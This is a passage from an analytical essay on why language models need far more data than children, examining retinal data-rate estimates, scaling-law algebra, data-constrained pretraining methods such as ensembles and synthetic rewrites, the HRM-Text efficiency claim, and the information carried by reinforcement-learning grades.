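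The weakest number is LeCun's 10 bytes per second per fibre. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded signals from guinea pig retinas responding to natural scenes, and estimated that a human retina, with about a million output fibres, sends roughly 10 million bits per second. That is 10 *bits* per second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the second adds much less information than the first. The corrected column below assumes it adds 20%, and uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus in place of the older one.

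| | LeCun's figures | Corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| Rate from both eyes | 160 million bits per second | 12 million bits per second |
| Visual data by age four | 1,150 terabytes | 86 terabytes |
| Text corpus | 20 terabytes | 66 terabytes |
| Visual data divided by text | 57 | 1.3 |

Most of the reduction comes from correcting the visual figure. With that correction and LeCun's original corpus, the ratio would be about 4. The correction has weaknesses too, because it extrapolates from guinea pigs to people and assumes that each fibre's signal is independent of its neighbours'.

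Bytes are also a crude measure of information. English text carries only about one bit per character once the predictable parts are removed, or about four bits per token instead of the sixteen used to store it. If we compress only the text this way, a four-year-old has seen about five times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has read, and a 12-year-old about 18 times as much. A fair comparison would compress the visual data too, since a child sees the same kitchen every morning and gets almost no new information from a few seconds of staring at a wall.

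Patel estimates that a person's senses together supply only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would mean the model receives far more data. At 100 billion tokens, a person receives about 260 tokens per waking second. The corrected retinal rate, at two bytes per token, is about 750,000 tokens per second. That is nearly 3,000 times higher, so Patel's estimate implies that almost everything the eye sends is redundant.

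Nobody knows how much of that signal a learner could discard without losing anything useful, so we can't yet say whether a child or a language model receives more data. After the correction, though, the raw volume of vision no longer gives a four-year-old a large lead. Many frontier models also train on images and video, and a complete comparison would have to include those in the model's total.

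### Models trained on a child's own view

Researchers can test what vision contributes by training models on what children see. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on 61 hours of video with transcribed speech, recorded by a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking life in that period. The model learned to match each frame with the words someone was saying at the time.

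The researchers then gave the model a word, such as "ball", and four pictures to choose from. It chose correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It could also recognise some objects in pictures unlike anything in the recordings. The model had no built-in knowledge of objects or of how words refer to them.

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on 200 hours of head-camera video from one child, using no words. On tests such as recognising objects, the best of them reached on average 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs.

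These results suggest that a child's view contains enough information for an ordinary network to learn some words and visual categories from a very small sample of it. They don't show that seeing the world reduces the amount of language a learner needs. Most of the words in the matching test name things that a camera can see, but a child also has to learn words such as "because" and "yesterday". Two hundred hours is a tiny share of childhood, and nobody has yet tested what a network could learn from all of it.

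The BabyLM competition has tested directly whether pictures help a model learn language. In 2024 it offered a corpus in which half of the 100 million words were paired with a total of 2.9 million pictures. Only three teams entered, and none beat the organisers' baselines. The best of those baselines averaged 65.2 on the text tests, almost the same as the 64.8 of the best text-only baseline. The only entry the following year also fell short of the baselines.

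This is only weak evidence against the value of vision. The pictures were captioned photographs from the web, which have little in common with a child's view of her own home. Models can learn shortcuts that let them ignore either the picture or the text. The organisers also suspect that the ready-made image data they supplied for copyright reasons held the models back.

### People who are blind, deaf or deafblind

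People who lack a major sense are not less intelligent in general, which is evidence that human intelligence doesn't depend on a huge volume of sensory data. People born blind lack knowledge of how things look, but they reason and learn new skills as well as sighted people do. Vision probably supplies most of the raw data that reaches a sighted child's brain, so a child born blind misses most of the data in LeCun's total.

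Mueller and colleagues write that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, but they also cite research that links visual experience to faster language learning. Vision therefore seems to speed up language learning without being necessary for it.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* extends the argument to deaf people. Patel says that those who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and still have full general intelligence. He is right about their intelligence, but he gives no source for his estimate of how much language they take in, and it is doubtful. A deaf child whose parents sign gets a complete language from birth, and signing conveys ideas about as fast as speech. She misses overheard speech, but she may see other people's signed conversations.

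Deaf children whose families don't sign are a more informative case, because some have little access to any language in their first years despite normal sight and touch. Many of these children have lasting difficulties with language, and some with other kinds of thinking. Abundant visual data evidently doesn't make up for missing language. This supports Patel's view that the volume of sensory data matters less than it seems, but it also suggests that a child can't do without a fairly modest amount of language.

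Deafblind people seem to provide the most extreme test. Helen Keller learned language through letters spelled into her hand, graduated from college and wrote books, but she had ordinary sight and hearing until she was 19 months old. People who are deafblind from birth are rarer, and their outcomes vary much more. It's hard to tell how much of that variation is due to the lack of input, because many of the conditions that cause deafblindness also affect the brain, and many deafblind children have had little teaching in a language they could perceive.

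Patel concludes that billions of sensory tokens are not what makes people smart. On this view, the extra data that sighted and hearing people receive is mostly redundant, so it can't explain their advantage over language models. The comparison is then between word counts, and a training corpus contains at least ten thousand times as many words as a child encounters.

Another reading is that sensory experience matters a great deal, but a fraction of it is enough. A blind child still hears, handles objects, moves around and finds out what happens when she drops a cup. Touch and sound can teach her that objects persist and have shapes, and that one event causes another. She also chooses what to explore, so she can look for whatever she doesn't yet understand, whereas a model in pretraining learns from text its developers selected in advance.

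The evidence from blind people doesn't decide between these readings. It shows that a large volume of visual data isn't required, but every blind child has some sensory experience and some control over it, and a text-only model has neither. To decide between the readings, researchers would have to give a model as much language as a child gets, along with a small amount of physical experience that it could direct itself. If the model then learned new tasks from a brief explanation, that would strongly support the second reading. If it still couldn't, the child's advantage would more likely come from how the brain learns or what it inherits. The head-camera studies don't test this, because their models could only watch what a child had already chosen to look at.

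## Whether larger models and repeated data can close the gap

A child's brain is also much larger than any language model. It will have about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel guesses that frontier models have around 5 trillion parameters. Larger models need less data to reach a given level of error. If one synapse is roughly equivalent to one parameter, models might learn as efficiently as people once they are ten or a hundred times larger, and nothing basic would be missing from current training.

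In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that larger models won't close the gap. He says that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data, while people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models. He doesn't show the algebra, which is short and makes clear what the argument depends on.

### What an infinitely large model would save

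The argument uses the best-known scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in their 2022 Chinchilla study:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The error measures how badly the model predicts new text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error from limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants from more than 400 training runs and found that α was 0.34 and β was 0.28.

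Patel starts from a compute-optimal model, whose developer has split a fixed amount of computation between size and data in the way that minimises error. The saving follows in four steps:

1. Training computation is proportional to N × D. At the best split, 1% more parameters must reduce the error exactly as much as 1% more data, which means that α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
2. The size term is therefore β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. Together they are 1.82 times the data term.
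3. If N becomes infinite, the size term disappears. The data term can then grow by a factor of 1.82 before the error is back where it started.
4. The data term grows slowly as D shrinks, so D can fall by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β), which is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5.

A, B and E cancel out, so the saving in data is the same for a compute-optimal model of any size. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues found problems with the original fit and re-estimated the constants. Their exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, imply that the data needed falls by a factor of about 7.

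The same formula gives the saving for finite increases in size.

| Increase in parameters | Data saved, original exponents | Data saved, refitted exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 20 times (5 trillion to 100 trillion) | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
| Infinite | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

A model with as many parameters as a brain has synapses would therefore need between a fifth and a quarter of the data. Nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse, but this hardly affects the argument, since even infinitely many parameters wouldn't reduce the data needed much further.

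Patel's result understates the saving for many real models, because developers often train models that are smaller than compute-optimal on more text, since smaller models are cheaper to run. The Chinchilla study recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 670 per active parameter. A model that is small for its data gains more from extra size. If we count only DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters, infinite size would cut the data it needs by a factor of 23 with the formula's original constants and 77 with the refitted ones. If we count all 1.6 trillion parameters, the factors are only 4 and 8. Neither count is quite right, because the formula describes networks that use every parameter on every token, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro doesn't.

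But even the factor of 77 would fall far short of closing the gap. A person hears and reads roughly 280 million tokens by adulthood. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 118,000 times as much text, and after a 77-fold saving it would still need about 1,500 times as much as a person.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula extrapolates from fairly small models. The Chinchilla runs went up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so a network with 100 trillion parameters would be about 6,000 times larger than the largest model used to fit the formula. No one has checked whether the formula holds at that size.

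Adding separate terms for model size and data may also be wrong when data is scarce. In the formula, cutting the training text from 400 million tokens to 100 million raises the error by the same amount whatever the model's size. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the error rose more in larger models, so extra size helped less when there was less text. If that also holds for much larger models, an infinitely large model would save even less data than Patel thinks.

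The other assumptions could make Patel's conclusion too pessimistic. The constants describe one way of training, in which the model sees each token once. A better method would have different constants and might let a model learn far more from the same text. His calculation can't rule this out, and he doesn't claim it does. He concludes that people are on a different scaling curve, which is compatible with engineers finding a training method that follows that curve too.

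Prediction error is also a doubtful measure of ability. The essayist Gwern Branwen points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, although it is far worse at almost everything else. So a learner could plausibly be as capable as a person while predicting text much worse than current models do. In that case, the amount of data needed to keep the error constant isn't quite the amount needed for human-level ability.

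### How much human text is left

If larger models can't make up for a lack of data, developers could add more data, but the supply is limited. In a 2024 estimate that researchers still cite, Villalobos and colleagues put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure allows for differences in quality and for training on the same text more than once. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

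DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the central estimate of the stock of text. Training on nine times as much text would roughly halve the data term in the Chinchilla formula, a real but limited improvement. After that, developers would have to wait for new text. The stock of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold, according to figures that *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites from earlier research. The central estimate leaves out private messages, images, video and text that models write.

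This has given researchers a practical reason to ask how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text when computation is not a constraint. That is close to a child's situation, so the results are better evidence about sample efficiency than an extrapolated formula is.

### Training on the same text many times

The simplest way to use more computation is to train on the same text again. Each complete pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training for up to four epochs is almost as good as training on the same number of tokens of fresh text, but that further repeats quickly lose value. They adapted the Chinchilla formula by replacing D with an "effective" amount of data in which each repeat counts for less than the one before. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that this effective amount has a ceiling, however many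 epochs are run. With Muennighoff's constants, the ceiling is about 16 times the amount of unique text.

The four-epoch rule may not apply to frontier models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extrapolates from a newer scaling law and finds that the rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained at close to the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. The recommended number of epochs falls as models get larger or are trained on more tokens per parameter.

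Training for too many epochs makes a model worse. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. With standard settings, a 300-million-parameter model eventually began to overfit: it memorised its training text and got worse at predicting other text. Making the model larger didn't solve the problem, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million.

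The remedy was weight decay, a familiar technique that discourages memorising by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Larger models then again did better than smaller ones, but the gains soon levelled off. According to the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted, an infinitely large model would have an error of 3.43, only about 0.04 lower than the 1.4-billion-parameter model. An error of 3.43 corresponds to a perplexity of about 31, compared with 43 for the best model with standard settings.

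Training several models and averaging their predictions worked better than training one larger model. The models in such an ensemble train on the same text but start from different random parameters. Three 300-million-parameter models together performed better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One proposed explanation is that each model happens to learn different useful patterns in the text, so the average draws on more of them.

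Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models was as good as a standard model trained on 3.75 times as much text. Their headline figure is 5.17 times, but this is an estimate for infinitely many infinitely large models, reached by fitting one curve to the end points of others. When they repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the saving stayed roughly constant. This suggests the methods would still help with far more text, which is encouraging for developers, but there is no sign that the saving would grow from a factor of five to a factor of a thousand.

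In the same paper, Kim and colleagues tested adding a skill to a model that already knows a lot, which bears on Patel's complaint that each new skill takes too much data. They further trained 3-billion-parameter Llama models on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model with standard settings averaged 39.2% after 73 billion tokens of the same kind of text. They report this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. But part of the reduction comes from better settings. Smaller batches alone raised the average on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the 73-billion-token model was not tuned in the same way.

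### The largest saving so far

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, report a larger factor. They trained a network with 1.8 billion parameters for a public challenge called Slowrun, which fixes the training text at 100 million tokens and puts almost no limit on computation. At the start of each two-epoch cycle, they raised the learning rate, which is how far each correction moves the parameters, and then lowered it again. The high rate pushes the network away from its current solution, and the low rate lets it settle on another. They saved a copy at the end of each cycle and trained each copy partly to match the one before it. They then used held-out text to set each copy's weight in a combined prediction.

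After 960 epochs in total from five starting points, the combined copies matched the error of a standard model trained on about 12.9 times as much text. On three tests of simple science questions and everyday physical reasoning, they matched a standard model trained on an average of 16 times as much text.

An ordinary ensemble of eight heavily regularised networks accounts for most of that factor. It already achieved a factor of about 10 relative to the baseline, nanochat, which is a public recipe for training small models. The new method raised this to 12 with the same 256 epochs, and only to 12.9 with nearly four times as many. The factor of 5.17 in Kim and colleagues' paper is relative to a different baseline, so comparing it with 12.9 doesn't show how much the field improved in between.

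A 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency makes 100 million tokens equivalent to about 1.3 billion, still short of the 2.5 to 5 billion that in-context learning seems to require. So even with the best current methods, a model trained on a child's amount of text may be unable to learn a task from an explanation. This is a guess, because models with the same prediction error can have different abilities, and none of the three tests measures this ability.

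A child can reasonably be compared with a model that reads everything 960 times, because a brain also performs a great deal of computation for each word it gets. On Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP by age 18, or 2 × 10¹⁵ for each of the roughly 280 million tokens a person has heard or read. Mandal and colleagues' longest run took at least 10¹³ FLOP per token of text, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took only 3 × 10¹¹. Much of the brain's computation goes to seeing, moving and other things besides language, but these figures still make it plausible that people learn from little data partly by doing far more computation on it. The experiments lack a way to keep turning extra computation into better learning, since the returns from more epochs, larger networks and more copies all diminish quickly.

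Weak baselines are a recurring problem in this research, as they were with pre-pretraining on artificial data. Several groups had reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words, make much better use of scarce text than ordinary models. Xu and colleagues reproduced the result with 257-million-parameter models and 100 million tokens, where the diffusion model had an error of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's error was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. (The diffusion figures are upper bounds, so the true errors may be slightly lower.) Hiding some of the input still helped an ordinary model a little. Training it to also predict the next token from partly hidden text helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data.

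### Having a model write more text

Developers can also use computation to produce new training text from existing text, much as a student explains a chapter in her own words.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started with 200 million tokens of web text and had a language model rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia. They then trained a 300-million-parameter model on the originals and the rewrites. Although the rewrites read differently from web pages, the model predicted ordinary web text as well as one trained on 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of each document into one long "megadoc" raised this to 1.64 times. The best method, which split each document into pieces and inserted explanations of how each part leads to the next, raised it to 1.80 times.

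Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, wrote the new text. Some of what the small model learned may therefore have come from Llama's training data and not from the 200 million tokens. The researchers acknowledge this risk, particularly for the inserted explanations. They expect the gains to remain if the model that writes the new text is trained only on the same limited text, but they could not test this directly because a model trained on so little can't follow instructions to rewrite text.

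Yang and colleagues' *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025) mostly avoids the problem. The researchers searched a corpus for pairs of related documents and trained a model to write one member of each pair from the other. That model then wrote new documents for the whole corpus. It had learned only from the corpus, although a separate ready-made model found the pairs. The researchers trained models of 3 and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, including repeats. Compared with repeating the real text, the new documents produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have produced. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of data, this matches the gain from about six times as much real text. This conversion is rough, but the experiment is important because it used far more text than the others.

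| Method | Source | Real text | Model | Data saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 200 million tokens | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.1 times (2.3 extrapolated) |
| Ensemble with strong weight decay | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 200 million tokens | five of 1.4 billion | 3.75 times (5.2 extrapolated) |
| Partly hidden input | Xu and colleagues | 200 to 400 million tokens | up to 1.4 billion | 1.3 times, on top of strong weight decay |
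| Hundreds of saved copies | Mandal and colleagues | 100 million tokens | 1.8 billion per copy | 12.9 times, against nanochat |
| Rewritten text and megadocs | Kim and colleagues, 2026 | 200 million tokens | 300 million | 1.5 to 1.8 times, with help from Llama |
| Related documents | Yang and colleagues | a twentieth of the comparison corpus | 3 and 6 billion | perhaps 6 times |

Some of these savings would multiply if developers combined the methods. Kim and colleagues found in 2026 that rewriting still helped when they also used ensembles. But several of the methods work by preventing a network from memorising, so their savings overlap, and multiplying every factor in the table would exaggerate the possible saving.

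### The claim that HRM-Text needs 900 times less text

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, report a far larger saving. Their billion-parameter model cost about $1,500 to train, and they say it competes with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters trained on 100 to 900 times as many tokens.

HRM-Text is a language model with two modules, one of which updates several times for each update of the other. It runs through them repeatedly before producing each token, which takes about four times as much computation per token as an ordinary network of the same size. The researchers skipped ordinary pretraining and trained it only on pairs of instructions and responses. They corrected it only on the responses, and when it processed a word in an instruction, it could use the words after it as well as those before it.

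The range of 100 to 900 compares the 40 billion unique tokens in HRM-Text's training with the total tokens of the other models. HRM-Text was trained on some of its text more than once, for a total of 60 billion tokens. Counting that repetition lowers the range to between 67 and 600. One comparison model, Huginn, had only 0.8 trillion tokens and falls outside the range, though HRM-Text beat it on nearly every test.

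A bigger problem than counting is that much of the training data came from larger models. Wang and colleagues label most of their mathematical and reasoning data as synthetic. One of those sources, OpenMathInstruct-2, consists largely of problems and solutions that Nvidia generated with Llama 3.1 405B, a model trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Another, OpenThoughts2, contains answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues removed the long chains of reasoning from such data but kept the final answers. They also used FLAN, a very large collection of existing language tasks converted into instructions, which includes training questions from several of the benchmarks in their comparison. They checked for copies of the test questions and found only a slight sign of a problem on one benchmark, but training on the same kind of question still gives a model an advantage.

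Their own control experiments show how much this data matters. These used ordinary transformers, the standard design for language models, trained on the same text with the same amount of computation. MMLU is a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, GSM8K of school mathematics problems, and MATH of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
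| HRM-Text, 1 billion parameters | 60 billion | 60.7% | 84.5% | 56.2% |
| Transformer, 1 billion, same data and same training method | 170 billion | 53.2% | 75.1% | 48.4% |
| Transformer, 1 billion, same data, standard method | about 170 billion | 40.6% | 48.4% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 9 trillion | 58.0% | 77.7% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 4 trillion | 59.6% | 38.4% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 36 trillion | 64.5% | 53.0% | 34.2% |

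An ordinary transformer with the standard training method scored slightly higher on MATH than Qwen3.5, which had about 200 times as many training tokens. The data must explain this result, since the transformer used neither the new design nor the new training method. With the new training method, the transformer also matched Llama 3.2 on MATH and came close on GSM8K. The new design then added 7 to 10 points on each test, a substantial improvement but far from equivalent to having several hundred times as much data.

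HRM-Text is therefore good evidence that data density matters. Forty billion tokens of clear questions and answers can teach a small model more mathematics than trillions of tokens of web text. But the models that wrote the answers had to be trained first, so HRM-Text doesn't show that a network can learn this from scratch with so little data. People also learn from textbooks and teachers, so relying on others' answers isn't a problem in itself. However, a student takes in a few hundred million tokens at most by the end of school, and HRM-Text was trained on more than a hundred times that.

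### Very large networks trained on very little

All of these experiments used networks far smaller than a brain. Kim and colleagues' largest single model had seven parameters for each token of text, and Mandal and colleagues' had 18. An adult has about 360,000 synapses for each token of language she has heard or read. As the ratio rises from 18 to 360,000, something might change that no extrapolation from small models would predict.

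*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a way to close the gap. Branwen notes that GPT-3 had roughly a thousandth as many parameters as a brain has synapses, yet seemed to know much more than a thousandth of what a person knows. He suggests that brains use their extra capacity to generalise rather than to store facts. On this view, a brain is a hugely oversized network that learns from a small and varied set of experiences at a very high learning rate.

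This has some precedents in small networks. A network that has memorised its training examples sometimes begins to generalise after much more training. Researchers call this grokking. Error can also fall, rise and then fall again as a network grows past the size it needs to memorise its training examples. A high learning rate can throw a network out of a narrow solution that fits only the training examples and into a broader one that also works on new examples, which is the "catapult" of the title. Branwen expects a network trained this way to perform badly until near the end and to remember few details of what it has seen. That would fit how slowly children develop and how little people can recite of what they have read.

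If Branwen is right, scaling laws would never show it, because researchers fit them to networks trained at moderate learning rates and would abandon a catapulting run early, when its error looked terrible. Branwen calls the idea "unlikely".

The data-limited experiments give his hypothesis little support so far. With strong weight decay, oversized networks keep improving, as the hypothesis requires, but they improve smoothly towards a limit, with no sudden jump. Mandal and colleagues cycled between high and low learning rates, which resembles part of his recipe, and found that when one network went through very many cycles, the later copies were individually worse. However, experiments on networks of this size can't refute a claim about networks thousands of times larger.

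Branwen proposes training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, using a learning rate that repeatedly rises to a high value, then testing them on hard arithmetic and on small images with tiny alterations that fool current networks but not people. To test sample efficiency, it would be better to train a model on only as much text as a child encounters and then see whether it can learn an unfamiliar task from a short explanation.

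Such a test would take relatively little compute. Training a network with 5 trillion parameters for ten epochs on a BabyLM corpus of 130 million tokens would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even a network with 100 trillion parameters would take under a tenth. Memory is the greater difficulty. At two bytes each, 100 trillion parameters would fill about 1,400 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and training needs several times more memory than storing the parameters. A clear success would be strong evidence that earlier models fell short because they were too small. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the hypothesis doesn't specify the learning rate or the choice of text, so researchers would have to try many combinations before rejecting it.

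## How much a model learns from one graded attempt

Developers who run short of new text can put more of their computation into reinforcement learning (RL). The main objection to relying on RL is its weak training signal, since a pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was.

### The information in a pass or fail

A grade carries more information the harder it was to predict. If a model passes a task with probability p, the average information in its grade, in bits, is

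H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When the probability of passing, p, is 0.5, a graded attempt gives exactly one bit of information on average. At p = 0.01, a pass gives 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts, so it adds 0.066 bits to the average. Failures add only 0.014 bits because each was almost certain in advance. The total is 0.081 bits. At p = 0.001, the total is 0.011 bits, so a model that passes one time in a thousand needs about 88 attempts to get as much information as a model that passes half the time gets from one.

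In a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compares this with supervised learning, where the model sees the right answer whether or not it would have found that answer itself. If only one answer is right and the model has probability p of giving it, seeing it provides −log₂ p bits, so a weak model learns more from it than a strong one.

| Pass rate | Bits from a grade | Bits from seeing the answer | Average attempts per pass | Chance that eight attempts all get the same grade |
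|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.6 | 100 | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |

The last column matters because of how GRPO, a widely used RL method, works. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the training program compares each grade with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so in the simplest version each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The program then makes every token of a passing attempt more likely, including any mistaken steps. If all eight fail, every grade equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

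Developers therefore look for tasks that the model passes about half the time. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates that a group of eight attempts with two passes provides 0.81 bits per attempt, and a group with one pass provides 0.54. Programs that learn a game by playing against copies of themselves automatically stay near a 50% pass rate, which Patel thinks is one reason the method has worked so well.

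### Ord's comparison with pretraining

The philosopher Toby Ord combined the one-bit limit with the length of the attempts in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000, so identifying one token takes about 16 bits. At the start of pretraining, a model can learn at most that much from each token. Later, when the model can predict most of the text, Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits.

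For RL, Ord uses the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as a guide. Its first version wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. If each attempt yields one bit, the model learns less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. For long tasks that a model does by itself, such as software projects, he guesses a million tokens per attempt.

Dividing 3 bits by these figures gives ratios of 30,000 and 3 million. In his summary, Ord puts the loss of information at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. This is somewhat lower than his inputs imply, perhaps because he also had shorter attempts in mind.

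He checks the pretraining figure by estimating that GPT-4 has 10¹² parameters, or about 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and learned from about 10¹³ tokens. That also comes to 3 bits per token, but the agreement depends on counting 32 bits per parameter. Many networks work almost as well with each parameter rounded to four bits. Counting only four bits would give 0.4 bits per token, which is still thousands of times the RL figure.

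The totals for actual RL training runs are small. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates two of them. In the company's own experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems and so received at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL directly after pretraining, made 5.3 million attempts and so received at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. At Ord's 3 bits per token, a model gets that much from pretraining on about 15 novels.

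### Spending computation to find good data

Patel describes RL as a way to produce data. On this view, most of the computation goes into finding attempts that pass. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it writes 10 million tokens on average to find one solution. Training on that solution then takes very little computation.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that GRPO makes a model produce hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, while a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice. Published figures are mostly lower. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 16 attempts each time a question came up in training, Thinking Machines used 32, and *Self-Distilled Reasoner* describes eight or more as typical. The total per question could still reach the hundreds if training repeats the same questions many times, and a task with a very low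 pass rate would need that many attempts to produce any success. Leading developers don't publish their numbers, so Patel may be right about them. The gap between 16 attempts and a student's one or two is still large, but it's much smaller than the gap between how much text models and people read.

### The cost of scaling RL further

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord tries to measure the returns to RL training directly. OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, with two charts of its AIME scores. In one, letting the model write about 100 times as much before answering raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much RL training raised it only from 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL training. OpenAI's chart for the next model, o3,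 fits this estimate fairly well, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL training.

Ord then estimates what it would take to match one step between GPT generations:

1. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining computation.
2. Earlier research suggests that a model needs about 1,000 times as much computation when answering to get the same benefit.
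3. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as computation at answering time, so a GPT-sized step needs 1,000,000 times as much RL.

The first millionfold increase took relatively little computation because developers started from almost nothing. Ord interprets a chart from xAI as showing that Grok 4 had already used as much computation for RL as for pretraining. Another millionfold increase would take a million data centres the size of the one that trained Grok 4, and five years of the world's electricity.

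The five-year estimate is roughly right. If RL is half of the total, a millionfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 500,000 rather than a million, but this makes no practical difference to the estimate. The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so five years' supply divided by a million is 150 gigawatt-hours. A data centre with 200,000 chips, drawing perhaps 300 megawatts, would use that in three weeks. Grok 4 probably took longer to train, so five years may be too low.

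The slopes are the weak part of Ord's argument. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) objects that he read them off a handful of points on charts without numbered axes. It also cites a study in which a better RL algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though with far less computation than o1 or o3 used. Doubling the slope halves the number of orders of magnitude needed, so a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 times as much RL instead of 1,000,000 times. Developers could plausibly afford a good part of that increase.

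In November 2025, Ord expected that scaling up RL by another 10 to 100 times might bring one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which the easy gains would end. His estimate is a reasonable warning about repeating o1's training method on a larger scale. It applies much less to RL with better algorithms and a wider range of tasks, and Epoch AI thinks both have probably improved a lot since o1.

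### Why a few bits can change so much

RL often improves a model quickly, though it would barely affect one if the number of bits in a training signal measured its usefulness. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, starts from this puzzle. Strong gains can appear within ten training steps, which provide at most 5,120 bits at DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 512 attempts per step.

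The post answers that the bits from pretraining and RL carry different information. Pretraining corrects the model on every word, including the many that have little to do with whether an argument succeeds, while a grade measures only success. The post reports that training a model to predict every token of its successful attempts works less well in practice than RL, although it should work better if only the number of bits mattered. Ord and Patel both accept part of this reply. Ord gives the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board as an example of low-value information.

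The most direct evidence comes from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers froze Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, and used RL to train 13 new numbers that adjust the existing weights along fixed directions. The numbers take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. In an earlier study by Zeng and colleagues, training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%, so training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of that improvement.

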